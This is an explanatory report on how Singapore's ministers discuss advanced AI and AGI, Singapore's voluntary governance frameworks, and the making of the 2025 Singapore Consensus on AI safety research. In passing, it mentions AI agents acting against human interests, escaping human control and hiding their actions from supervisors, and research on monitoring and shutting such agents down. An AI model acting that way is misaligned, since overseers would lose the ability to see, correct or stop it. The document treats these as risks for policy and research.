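# How Singapore's ministers talk about advanced AI, and the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

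## Background: who speaks for Singapore on AI, and what the talk of general AI means

Singapore is a city-state of about six million people in South-East Asia. It builds no frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), but its government has been prominent in international discussions of how to make such models safe. In April 2025 it hosted a conference at which more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting report is called the Singapore Consensus. The government's main voices on advanced AI are Lawrence Wong, the prime minister, and Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information.

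General-purpose AI is different from artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the terms sound alike. General-purpose AI can do a wide range of tasks and is in daily use. For example, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a letter, write software and summarise a contract. AGI is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Whether it is close, distant or already here depends partly on who is defining it, and Singapore has no official definition.

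### Why the definition of AGI is in dispute

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has instead described a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task a person can. A system with odd gaps in its abilities could meet OpenAI's standard but not Hassabis's if the gaps mattered little to employers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions had also narrowed over time. As robots kept failing at jobs like folding laundry, people dropped physical tasks from the definition, and AGI came to mean doing what a person could do at a computer with an internet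 connection.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make the term measurable. Their standard is the cognitive breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. Using a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of ability testing, they divided cognition into ten areas, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and gave each a tenth of the total score. A system that scores 100% is an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, warn that the score measures human-level ability and does not directly predict automation. A model could therefore score well below 100% and still change many jobs.

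The proposal has not ended the dispute. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the educated adult as a yardstick because human cognition is not itself general, and favors measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) is more favorable to the psychological tests but notes that the definition leaves open whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough for a system to qualify. This matters to a government because a program that acts on its own can do different kinds of damage from one that answers questions.

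The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They add that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, because people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

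### What the heads of AI companies have predicted

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Goldman (2025) recalled this claim seven months later in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, by which time Altman was saying that the term was not useful. He had already called AGI "a very sloppy term" in a Bloomberg interview of 5 January 2025, which PYMNTS reported in *Sam Altman*, and had pointed to OpenAI's own scale of five levels, any of which somebody might call AGI. In early 2026 Sarma and colleagues wrote that some credible forecasters, including leaders of frontier laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years, or between 2027 and 2030. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models already amount to a kind of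 AGI, because Anthropic's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers.

Company heads see unreleased models before anyone else does, so their forecasts are informative, but they also have a product to sell. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, found that many researchers regarded the talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing. A minister in a country without a frontier laboratory hears both views but has no unreleased model of her own to inspect.

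### Who decides in Singapore

Wong was deputy prime minister until May 2024. According to the President's Office (2024), Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong told the president on 13 May that he would resign two days later and recommended Wong as his successor. Wong took office on 15 May. He was still deputy prime minister when he launched National AI Strategy 2.0, the country's AI plan, in December 2023, although official documents now tend to give him his present title.

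He is also the finance minister, and he kept both posts in the July 2026 reshuffle (The Straits Times, *Changes in Singapore’s Cabinet*, 2026). In his Budget speech on 12 February 2026, he announced a National AI Council that he would chair. Its members include the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, and the ministers for health and for digital development (Mothership, 2026). The council is responsible for driving AI "missions" in manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare. Its main purpose is to get AI into use, and safety is part of its work as a condition of doing that well.

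Teo runs the ministry responsible for AI day to day. In 2023 she was minister for communications and information. The government renamed her department the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) in 2024. MDDI (2024) told parliament that the new name recognised work the ministry was already doing, including AI governance. Teo was still its minister on 17 November 2026, when CNA's *Singapore to safeguard access to critical AI infrastructure* (2026) reported her assurances to businesses about new American controls on advanced chips.

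The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) does much of the detailed work. It is a statutory board, a public body with its own legal footing, and it promotes the digital industry and regulates telecommunications and media. It also acts as the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), the country's privacy regulator. The same agency is thus responsible for growing the industry and for writing the guidance that might restrain it. This helps to explain why so much of the guidance is meant to help companies that want to adopt AI, though it does not make the guidance weak.

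The Singapore AI Safety Institute handles safety testing and research. IMDA gave that role to the Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), on 22 May 2024, a week after Wong took office, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). A S$50 million grant from IMDA and the National Research Foundation has funded the centre since October 2022. According to the institute's *About Us* page, IMDA develops baseline policy and represents the institute abroad, while the centre does the technical work. Much of that work is testing. The institute has studied with its Korean counterpart whether AI agents, systems that plan and carry out actions with little supervision, leak data during routine tasks. It has also worked with Japan's institute to translate local safety tests into other languages, because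 some failures appear only outside English. The institute has an advisory role, but IMDA and the ministry set policy.

### The habit of voluntary frameworks

These institutions follow an approach that predates ChatGPT. On 23 January 2019, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework, which IMDA (2019) presented as the first in Asia to give companies detailed guidance they could use immediately. Its two principles are that decisions involving AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should be human-centric, meaning that people's safety and well-being come first. A second edition followed a year later.

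In that edition, the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), the PDPC repeatedly describes the framework as voluntary. The PDPC also states that following it exempts nobody from existing law, including data protection law and the requirements of sectors such as finance and healthcare. It says the framework does not address legal liability, the effect of AI on employment, or catastrophic failure after a cyber-attack on an organisation that depends heavily on AI.

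IMDA and the PDPC next launched AI Verify, a testing framework with a software toolkit, as a pilot on 25 May 2022. Developers and owners of an AI system can use it to test the system's claimed performance against a set of principles, according to MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines among the companies that the framework's developers consulted. The government made the code public in June 2023, and an update in May 2025 extended the framework to generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. By involving companies that might be expected to resist outside testing, the government gains their expertise but also lets them help decide what counts as a good result.

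Teo defended the approach at a technology conference in June 2023. She said that safety and adoption go together, much as brakes and seatbelts give people the confidence to use the roads, and that effective safeguards would take time and good research to discover (Teo, 2023, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*). The second point implies that nobody yet knows which rules would work. That gives a government a reason to hold back from binding rules, apart from any wish to please industry, and a reason to care about the research agenda.

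Teo showed the same caution in parliament. In November 2023 the opposition MP Louis Chua asked what Singapore would do next after signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk that governments had just agreed in Britain. Teo referred him to four earlier replies and listed international partnerships, including an exercise to match AI Verify with the US government's risk framework. She announced no new law in her answer, which appears in the Ministry of Communications and Information's *Government’s Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* analysis describes the approach as light-touch, which is fair as far as AI-specific duties go.

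### Rules about ability and rules about use

Capability-agnostic governance means rules based on how a system is used, what it may do and what harm could follow, rather than on a forecast of how intelligent AI will become. The PDPC's closest terms are "algorithm-agnostic" and "technology-agnostic", which it uses to mean that the 2020 framework applies whatever method or software a company uses.

A law with a capability threshold might require a developer to notify the government once its model can complete, unaided, a software project that would take a person several weeks. The duty would begin when the model passes a test, even if nobody has yet put it to work. Sarma and colleagues recommend a milestone of this kind to American planners, as a signal to revise their assumptions rather than as a legal duty. A different kind of rule might require a person's approval before each large payment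 by any AI agent with permission to move customers' money. That duty would begin when the agent receives the permission, regardless of its ability, so a brilliant model that only drafts emails would be exempt.

The 2020 framework leans heavily towards the second type, and none of its guidance depends on when AGI arrives. The PDPC says an autonomous decision in medical diagnosis, for example, arguably affects people more than a product recommendation does, so it calls for more care. Companies can also consider whether a mistake is reversible when they decide how closely a person should supervise a system. The technology still matters somewhat, since the PDPC lists the "nature and complexity" of the AI among the factors that determine how much of the guidance a company should adopt.

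A use-based rule still works if a forecast is wrong, but it mainly reaches the organisations that deploy AI and does little about a developer whose model is dangerous before anyone deploys it. A capability threshold can catch that model early, but only if someone can measure the relevant ability. This is difficult. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often stop distinguishing between top models within two years of release.

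### Four questions to put to a minister's statement

Ministers can sound alarmed about AI without predicting anything, and even their extensive predictions may not include a promise to act. Four questions distinguish alarm, predictions and promises.

1. Does the statement predict a capability? "AI will change everything" does not. "AI will do most office work as well as people" does.
2. Does it give a date? A forecast without one is hard to prove wrong, and it puts little pressure on policy.
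3. Does it name a harm? Job losses, fraud and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system, call for different responses.
4. Does it commit the government to act? A law or a funded programme counts for more than an appeal to other countries, and an appeal counts for more than an expression of concern.

In a speech in June 2023, Teo described what AI offers as "human-like intelligence, potentially a very high form of it". She was predicting a capability, though "potentially" weakens the prediction, and she gave no date. She said that inappropriate use could do great harm and compared it to the improper use of electrical appliances, which can electrocute people, but she did not say which harm from AI she had in mind. She committed the government to the public release of AI Verify and a foundation to develop it, though companies remained free to ignore both.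 The laboratory leaders' forecast of AGI within one to four years also predicts a capability, but it includes a date and mentions no harm or government action.

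## December 2023 to March 2025: human-level machines forecast without a date

On 4 December 2023, Lawrence Wong launched National AI Strategy 2.0 at the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), a gathering of researchers, officials and company representatives. In *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, Wong (2023) said that AI had so far been mainly about pattern recognition. He said that in time to come there would be AI systems with agency, able to carry out transactions, and machines with "human-level cognitive abilities and the capacity for self-awareness" that made decisions independently. He expected all this to reshape life in every society.

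The forecast took up one sentence of a long speech, and most of the rest was about the AI of 2023 and what Singapore could do with it. Neither Wong nor Teo made as strong a prediction again in their main speeches and interviews over the next fifteen months.

### A forecast with no deadline and no harm attached

Wong did not use the term AGI, but human-level cognitive ability is close to most definitions of it. Self-awareness goes further, since neither OpenAI's definition nor the ten-part test of Hendrycks and colleagues requires it. Wong also said, without offering evidence, that such machines "will" come, whereas Teo had said "potentially" six months earlier.

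The government does not seem to have treated the sentence as a planning assumption. In February 2026 the MP Darryl David asked whether it had studied the possibility of sentient AI arising in Singapore's networks. MDDI (2026) replied that there was no evidence that today's systems were sentient, and that the government had not studied the subject specifically. Sentience, the capacity to feel, is not quite the same as self-awareness, but a government that expected self-aware machines would probably have studied sentience too.

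Nobody could ever show Wong's forecast of human-level machines to be wrong, because "in time to come" sets no date. He also used the phrase loosely. Later in the speech he joked that AI had not yet helped him write his speeches, but that in time to come it would be able to draft a fairly decent one. He thus used the same phrase for a task that chatbots could nearly do already and for machines that might have been decades away.

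The harms he listed could all come from the systems of 2023. He mentioned deepfakes, scams, cyber-attacks and misinformation, and warned that a model that works well 99% of the time could still wreak havoc in the remaining 1%. He also said that research, coding and writing were no longer safe from disruption, though he did not expect a jobless future. He named no harm specific to self-aware machines and did not mention loss of control.

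He promised regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and guard rails to stop experiments from causing systemic risks. He rejected strict rules for the time being, such as licensing only developers who could prove that their AI would cause no harm. He thought such a system would very likely stifle innovation.

Wong then argued that governance should ideally be global, because a single model's failure could have effects everywhere. He accepted that many countries saw AI as a zero-sum contest, and proposed working with "like-minded countries" on common rules. He did not propose a treaty or a new international body. Singapore had already matched its framework with the American one and planned research with Britain's new AI Safety Institute.

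None of these policies depended on Wong's forecast of human-level machines. Chng's (2023) news article, *New Singapore AI masterplan focuses on using tech for good*, covered the 99% remark, the licensing example and the call for global governance, but left out the forecast.

### What the strategy funds

The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) is a plan for getting more out of AI. It sets out 15 actions for the following three to five years, which overlap with the years when some laboratory leaders now expect AGI. The actions include buying more computing power, opening government data to developers and attracting corporate AI centres.

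The strategy has three research priorities:

- Responsible AI is work on making systems safe and trustworthy. It includes reducing bias, improving reliability and making it possible for outsiders to audit a model.
- Resource-efficient AI is work on using less data, computing power and energy. Wong said that these costs were pertinent to a small country.
- Reasoning AI is work on helping models to understand logical and physical concepts and to explain their outputs, so that people can use them for more tasks.

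Wong chose these areas because he thought Singapore could develop a competitive advantage in them. The Civil Service College's *Powering Up AI Research in Singapore* traces them to a 2021–2022 report by the National Research Foundation, so they were probably not a response to any prediction of human-level machines. Only responsible AI is mainly about safety. Successful research on reasoning makes models more capable and could bring human-level machines closer.

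The talent target was to more than triple the number of AI "practitioners" (data scientists, machine-learning scientists and engineers) to 15,000. Wong distinguished them from a small group of "creators", who do cutting-edge research, and from the ordinary workers and companies that use AI products. The target makes most sense if people will be building and adapting AI systems for years. Roy Choudhury reported in *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore* that Teo has since said the country needs many more AI-proficient workers than it had envisaged.

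The strategy has a short passage on extreme risks. In it, officials listed concerns ranging from model quality and fair use to "fears around the loss of control and existential risks", and said that Singapore was open to all perspectives. They would first focus on making systems reliable and preventing misuse. They also promised research with partners on evaluations and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values.

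Officials wanted rules that varied with how AI is used. They contrasted AI that improves a video game with AI that helps a manager choose job candidates. This approach does not depend on how capable a system is, and none of the 15 actions includes a capability threshold. The officials chose it while acknowledging that "no party has full sight of the risks that might emerge".

Parliamentary criticism also concerned industrial policy. In *Global leadership in AI*, a speech of 5 February, the opposition MP Giam (2024) called for a fuller policy, with clearer outcomes for each industry and the aim of leading the world in selected AI fields. The government updated the strategy in May 2026, according to Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy* page.

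### The first SCAI and its 12 questions

Teo also spoke at the conference on 4 December and was more direct about danger than Wong. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Singapore Conference*, Teo (2023) warned that autonomous AI agents might act against the interests of human societies. She saw "no reason why it cannot happen", and said the world might then face an existential risk from AI, comparable to the one Singapore faces over water.

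Teo's comparison with water suggests that by "existential" she meant a threat to survival that a country can manage with foreign expertise and patient engineering. Singapore once imported up to 80% of its water. It sent people to the United States in the 1990s to learn membrane technology, and recycled water now meets up to 40% of its needs. Teo gave no date and did not say how capable an agent would have to be to pose such a threat, whereas Wong had predicted a capability without naming a harm it would cause.

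The conference ran from 4 to 6 December and had 42 delegates from 16 countries. The government organised it with the Topos Institute, a research organisation that works on tools for collaboration and modelling. According to Topos Institute's *SCAI* (2024), the participants came from universities such as MIT and Peking University and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta. They had to agree on foundational but answerable questions about AI and leave solutions for later. They started with 170 questions and narrowed them to 12 through debates and indicative votes. For each one, they wrote down their assumptions, the exact question and how others could recognise progress. They produced a 74-page report in three days.

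MDDI's *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI* (2023) lists all 12 questions. Several are about safety and control: how to make models reliable, how to find out which values AI should follow and build them in, and how to evaluate safety. Others are about who benefits, such as how to share high-quality data between countries, where to ensure fair competition, and how AI could improve education or solve important scientific problems. The delegates also asked which governance structures and regulations would work best, so their list did not assume Wong's answer.

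The ninth question is how to mitigate catastrophic risks and ongoing harms when people disagree about how severe, likely and urgent they are. Here the delegates did mention AGI, writing in the Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI Question 9* that catastrophes could happen even without it, because AI with narrow abilities could already put whole societies at risk. They recommended setting warning signs and thresholds in advance, based on measures such as computing power, demonstrations of dangerous abilities, job losses and cyber-attacks. They wanted decisions made before harm arose, so that people would not fail to react to a danger that grew gradually.

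This is close to a recommendation for capability thresholds. It appeared on a government website two days after Wong's speech, but it was not government policy. The organisers said in the foreword to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The SCAI Questions* (2023) that the questions did not necessarily represent their views or those of individual participants.

Four participants also served on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI: Jaan Tallinn, Marietje Schaake, Alondra Nelson and He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer and one of the conference directors. They flew to New York afterwards for the body's first in-person meeting, and Topos Institute reports that they used the questions to inform its discussions that week. Teo (2025), in *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, made a similar claim when she opened the second conference. Both accounts come from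 the organisers, and neither identifies a UN recommendation that the questions changed, but they do show how quickly a small state could put a text before an international body.

### Quieter language in 2024 and early 2025

As prime minister, Wong became more cautious about prediction. On 2 July 2024 he told students that guessing the next big growth industry was almost like guessing the next big stock, according to The Star's *Focus on mega trends rather than try to predict next big thing* (2024). He advised them to position themselves for large trends, including AI. He was talking about careers and industries, but a government can apply the same reasoning to AGI by preparing for the direction of change without relying on a predicted date.

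On 1 October he launched a new digital plan, Smart Nation 2.0. Wong (2024), in *PM Lawrence Wong at the Launch of Smart Nation 2.0*, compared AI to steam power and the internet and said that today's AI was the worst that anyone would experience in their lifetime. He was predicting steady improvement, but he didn't say what level of ability AI would reach, and he no longer mentioned human-level or self-aware machines.

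In her fullest interview of the period, at a Financial Times conference on 6 November 2024, Teo said that many countries sought leadership by helping to develop frontier models, whereas Singapore emphasised use by companies (Teo, 2024, *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at Financial Times Future of AI Summit*). She called AI "incredibly expensive" and said no organisation would keep paying for it without a return. She added that more than 65,000 public officers were already using a secure version of generative AI, partly because she thought policymakers had to use the technology to learn which guard rails would help.

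The interviewer, Geoff Dyer, asked whether Singapore needed new laws, and she answered "yes and no". A law against discrimination in hiring can apply whether a manager or an algorithm discriminates. Singapore's law against online falsehoods likewise covers false statements however they are made. Elections were an exception, and in October 2024 parliament had made it a crime, during an election period, to depict a candidate saying or doing something they had not. On jobs, she expected the real competition to be between people who could work with AI and people who could not. That view assumes that people remain useful alongside the machine, which AGI would put in doubt.

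Teo returned to loss of control several times, but usually in passing. At a Meta event on 3 October 2024, she listed the risk that models would act against human interests with no humans in the loop as one of several valid concerns (Teo, 2024, *Minister Josephine Teo's comments at Meta APAC AI Accelerator Finals 2024*). On a Tony Blair Institute panel in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before France's AI Action Summit, she named loss of control and loss of human oversight alongside job disruption and bias (Teo, 2025, *Minister Josephine Teo's Remarks at TBI panel on Global Leadership*). She presented them as worries that a government should address so that the public would support the use of AI, much like her argument about brakes and seatbelts in 2023.

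The Paris moderator also asked Teo to look ahead, a month after Sam Altman had written that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. She was willing to talk about a particular year, but her question was about cost and energy. She wondered whether 2025 would bring two "major recalculations", one of the costs and benefits of adopting AI and the other of how the world would meet its need for data centres.

A month later, a CNBC interviewer asked about warnings that AI might escape human control. Teo (2025), in *Minister Josephine Teo's Comments at CNBC Converge Live 2025*, recalled that governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit had discussed existential risks, while those in Paris had talked much more about adoption. She said near-term risks such as bias and cyber-attacks deserved attention, but that this did not mean forgetting longer-term ones, and added, "Some would argue that they are not so long-term."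 This was the closest she came to acknowledging predictions of early AGI, and she attributed the view to others.

In the texts reviewed here, neither minister gave a date for human-level AI or used the terms AGI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The texts are Wong's speeches of 4 December 2023 and 1 October 2024, Teo's remarks of 4 December 2023, 3 October 2024, 6 November 2024 and 9 February 2025, and her answers on risk, regulation and infrastructure on 12 March 2025. The main chapters of the strategy do not contain the terms either. The absence of "AGI" is weak evidence of a deliberate policy of avoiding it, because these texts are only part of what the ministers said about AI and no interviewer used the term with Teo.

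### Whether to wait

Wong argues against strict early rules because AI is a very general technology, its future uses are hard to predict, and regulators cannot keep up with all of them. His predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, had made the same point a month earlier. Goh (2023), in *While unknowns in AI remain, S’pore must gain experience, understand pitfalls*, reported Lee's view that most governments knew no more about AI than the technology industry did, and that Singapore needed experience before it could regulate wisely. Rules written too early might burden harmless uses of AI and fail to cover dangerous ones.

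Teo also made an argument about speed, telling CNBC that the government preferred to see how risks materialised and then take a targeted bill to parliament. The result might look like a patchwork, but each law would address an identifiable problem. The election law supports her argument, because parliament passed it about seven months before the general election of May 2025, and Singapore did not have to suffer a deepfake scandal of its own first.

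The licence that Wong rejected was easy to argue against, though, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never cause harm. Much depends on what people later do with it. A government could instead require developers to report dangerous test results, or to add safeguards once a model passes a threshold. His objection does not apply to these milder rules, and the SCAI delegates recommended something similar that same week.

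Wong also gave an argument against waiting. In the same speech he said that governments had largely taken a laissez-faire approach to social media and that "everyone is paying the price", in cyber-bullying, poorer mental health and misinformation. Ten months later, at the Smart Nation launch, he announced new legislation and a dedicated agency for victims of online harms, because going to court took time and companies sometimes ignored complaints. He noted that smartphones and social media had by then become the main ways people communicated. President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's head of state, feared a similar result with AI. In *Speech by President Tharman Shanmugaratnam at the Asia Tech x Summit*, he warned that leaving AI to "the law of the jungle" would let the largest companies set the norms for medicine, democracy and even warfare, although he too thought it unrealistic to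 ensure that AI only did good.

Singapore was not simply repeating the earlier mistake, because it had testing tools, voluntary frameworks and a parliament that could act quickly, and Teo was calling for international rules. In July 2024 she told Reuters that the future looked "messy" without them (Kok, 2024, *Singapore minister says future without international AI framework 'messy'*). But her method of watching and then legislating works best for harms that start small and are visible early, as election deepfakes were in other countries. It offers much less protection against an autonomous system that people cannot stop. The first serious case could also be the worst, and Wong himself had said that "you only need one model to fail".

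## April to June 2025: how the Singapore Consensus was made

On 26 April 2025, IMDA brought researchers, officials and company representatives together for a day in Singapore to discuss the safety of general-purpose AI at the second Singapore Conference on AI: International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety. They had to agree on which research might answer the questions that delegates had agreed on in 2023, when the solutions were left for later. Twelve days later, Singapore published the result as the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities.

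The date suited the researchers, because about 8,500 people were due in Singapore for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference that Teo believed had never been held in Asia before. The government organised a Singapore AI Research Week around ICLR and could invite specialists who were already coming. The date was more awkward for ministers, because a general election was due seven days later.

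### How the scientists drafted the text

Eight scientists made up the Expert Planning Committee. Max Tegmark worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Stuart Russell and Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj worked in Montreal, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Luke Ong at NTU in Singapore.

The timetable published by SCAI (2025) listed a morning keynote by Bengio, followed by three sessions on developing trustworthy systems, assessing risks, and controlling AI through monitoring and intervention. The finished report divides safety research into the same three areas. SCAI last updated the timetable two days before the meeting, so the committee had probably settled on this division before most participants arrived.

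The committee also wrote a consultation draft, which participants commented on in writing and in person and the drafters revised over several rounds. A single day would hardly have been enough to write the report from scratch. The three sessions and an hour of smaller breakout groups lasted five hours in total, or about three minutes for each of 100 participants, whereas the delegates of 2023 had spent three days on their questions. The 2025 participants could correct and extend the draft, but they had less opportunity to change what it was about.

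Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) describe *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as building on the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, which Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. The January report summarised the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the known safeguards work, but made no policy recommendations. The Singapore participants used that summary to decide what researchers should study next. For example, Teo recalled talking with some of them about frontier models becoming less predictable and harder to evaluate, and the Consensus lists more precise and valid tests of models among its priorities.

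Contributors did not have to agree on much. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a web page that introduces the report, gives the organisers' aim as "substantial consensus" on which areas of technical safety research are important. A contributor could accept that researchers should study how to shut down a misbehaving AI agent while believing that AGI is decades away, or that governments should leave AI companies alone. Like Singapore's own frameworks, the agreement did not depend on a forecast. A contributor's name on the report is therefore no evidence of that person's views on when AGI will arrive or how AI should be regulated.

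Singapore published the report on 8 May, five days after the election, and planned to present it to digital ministers later that month, according to MLex's *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). In late June the scientists released it again as a preprint, a research paper posted before journal review. The preprint made the report easier for other researchers to find and cite, and presented it as the work of named authors.

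### What the state supplied and what the scientists supplied

When IMDA announced SCAI, it expected 50 people from universities, industry and government. According to the official figure, more than 100 experts from 11 countries eventually contributed. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose fellow Dong Ting attended, counted nearly 100 researchers from more than a dozen countries and gave the dates as 26 to 27 April. CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) names nine of the countries: Singapore, the United States, China, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and South Korea. The two counts may differ because one covers attendees and the other covers everyone who contributed to the text.

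Davies (2025), in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*, reported for Euronews on the day of publication that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta all sent people to the conference. Attending did not commit the companies to anything. The preprint's 86 authors include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and staff of non-profit groups that test AI models, such as METR, but not the conference contributors from Anthropic, Meta and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

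The author list begins with the eight committee members, followed by a separate group of four (Stephen Casper, Wan Sie Lee, Sören Mindermann and Vanessa Wilfred), and then everyone else in alphabetical order. This suggests that the four did much of the writing and editing. Mindermann had been the scientific lead of the January report, which helps explain the continuity between the two documents. Lee and Wilfred work for IMDA.

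IMDA, with MDDI's support, provided the venue, the invitations, the staff and the name, and it probably had a hand in the text too. The committee supplied the programme, the first draft and a reputation that no government agency could have given the document. Teo thanked its members for their "intellectual rigour" in shaping the programme. There is no sign that officials steered the research priorities towards Singapore's interests, though they would have had the chance if they helped edit the text.

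IMDA officials explained what they hoped to gain from the Consensus in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the AI policy website of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They wrote that it would help governments keep local systems in line with the best international practice, and give the ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) a common language for coordinating research and regulation. Singapore chairs ASEAN's working group on AI governance, so it benefits from a shared vocabulary that originated in Singapore.

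### What Teo told the researchers

Teo opened the meeting, a week before polling day, by comparing AI with the election. She said voters could choose who governed them, but they would be at the receiving end of AI's opportunities and challenges "without much say over who ...", even if people called the technology "democratising".

She answered that Singapore as a nation still had choices. It might not produce the most advanced chips or models, but it could prepare for AI and contribute to governing it, "not just comment from the sidelines". Her answer only partly solves the problem she had raised. A government can speak for its citizens abroad, but voters had not chosen the experts in the room, and citizens had no more say over the research priorities than over the models.

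She then said that AI systems had become "more capable and autonomous" since the first conference, and could plan, delegate and carry out complex tasks. She added that running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the one behind the original ChatGPT, cost over 99% less than in late 2022. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were catching up with closed ones.

All of this described the present. Teo did not predict any particular capability, give a date or mention AGI. Her audience was familiar with the subject. Later that year Bengio, Song and Tegmark published their proposed test for AGI with Dan Hendrycks, another of the Consensus's authors. Teo's one claim about the future was conditional. She said the need to manage risks would become more pressing "the more powerful and accessible AI models become", which is true regardless of when or whether AGI arrives.

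She did name harms, including effects on jobs, deepfakes used for disinformation or scams, and "unsettling questions on AI alignment with human values and priorities". The last phrase is much milder than her warning of an existential risk in December 2023, even though AI systems had since moved towards acting on their own, the development that had worried her then.

Her commitments were modest. She said the meeting would "move from questions to action", by producing a roadmap for research and a better route from research into policy. She hoped the results would inform a ministers' meeting the following month. She announced no law and no new money for the research, but listed work already under way, such as a pilot that matched companies using generative AI with firms that could test it.

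Teo justified putting research first by saying that AI safety was still a young science. She said that Singapore's approach to AI otherwise rested on the same principle as its high standards for aviation, healthcare and finance. An aviation regulator can demand a safety test because engineers know which tests predict accidents. Nobody can yet say with much confidence which tests would do this for an AI agent. The argument is reasonable, but Teo did not say how much the science would have to improve before the government wrote binding rules, or what the government would do if AI capabilities improved faster than the science.

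### Why it mattered that Americans and Chinese both came

At the previous large international meeting on AI, the Paris summit in February, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration calling for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, among other things. Davies reported that experts had criticised the declaration at the time for not going far enough. The next such summit was not due until the following year, in India.

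Tegmark told Davies that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore had been clever to show that they did. He thought companies and rival governments had reasons to cooperate even while they competed. Companies could share their safety concerns without sharing their "secret sauce", and governments did not want a nuclear disaster in a rival's country any more than in their own.

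The argument works best for research that makes accidents less likely without making a model more useful. Suppose an American laboratory finds a reliable way to detect when an AI agent is hiding its actions from its human supervisors. If a Chinese laboratory adopts the method, the Americans lose little and are somewhat safer. The argument is weaker for research that also improves performance, since a more reliable agent is a better product and perhaps a better weapon. The two countries could therefore agree that a problem is important but still be unwilling to share their best solutions.

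Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua who also chairs an expert committee on AI governance in China, similarly called the report "a promising sign" of shared commitment "in an era of geopolitical fragmentation". Both men had helped plan the conference, so neither was a detached judge of its success. Still, the committee's membership supports their main point, since three scientists at American universities and two at a Chinese one put their names to the same list of priorities less than three months after Paris.

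Singapore was well placed to invite both groups. It had matched its AI framework with the American one and, in 2024, had made AI safety and governance a focus of its Digital Policy Dialogue with China. A list of priorities from Washington or Beijing would have been easier for researchers on the other side to ignore, or riskier for them to sign.

Accounts by IMDA officials and CISS describe the attendees as researchers, people from industry and policy specialists. Davies wrote that "leaders" from 11 countries attended, which could suggest presidents or ministers. The meeting showed that American and Chinese scientists could agree on what to study. The disagreement in Paris had been among governments, and neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to anything in Singapore.

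### Whether invited experts can form a world consensus

The words "consensus" and "global" in the official title are both open to objection. The participants came from 11 countries, or a dozen or so by the Chinese count, and the nine that CISS names are all large economies or, in Singapore's case, a rich one. No member of the planning committee worked at an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or continental Europe. Attendance was by invitation. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had been warning about extreme risks from AI for years, so the organisers may have favoured people who already shared that concern. A group chosen this way would agree more easily than the field as a whole.

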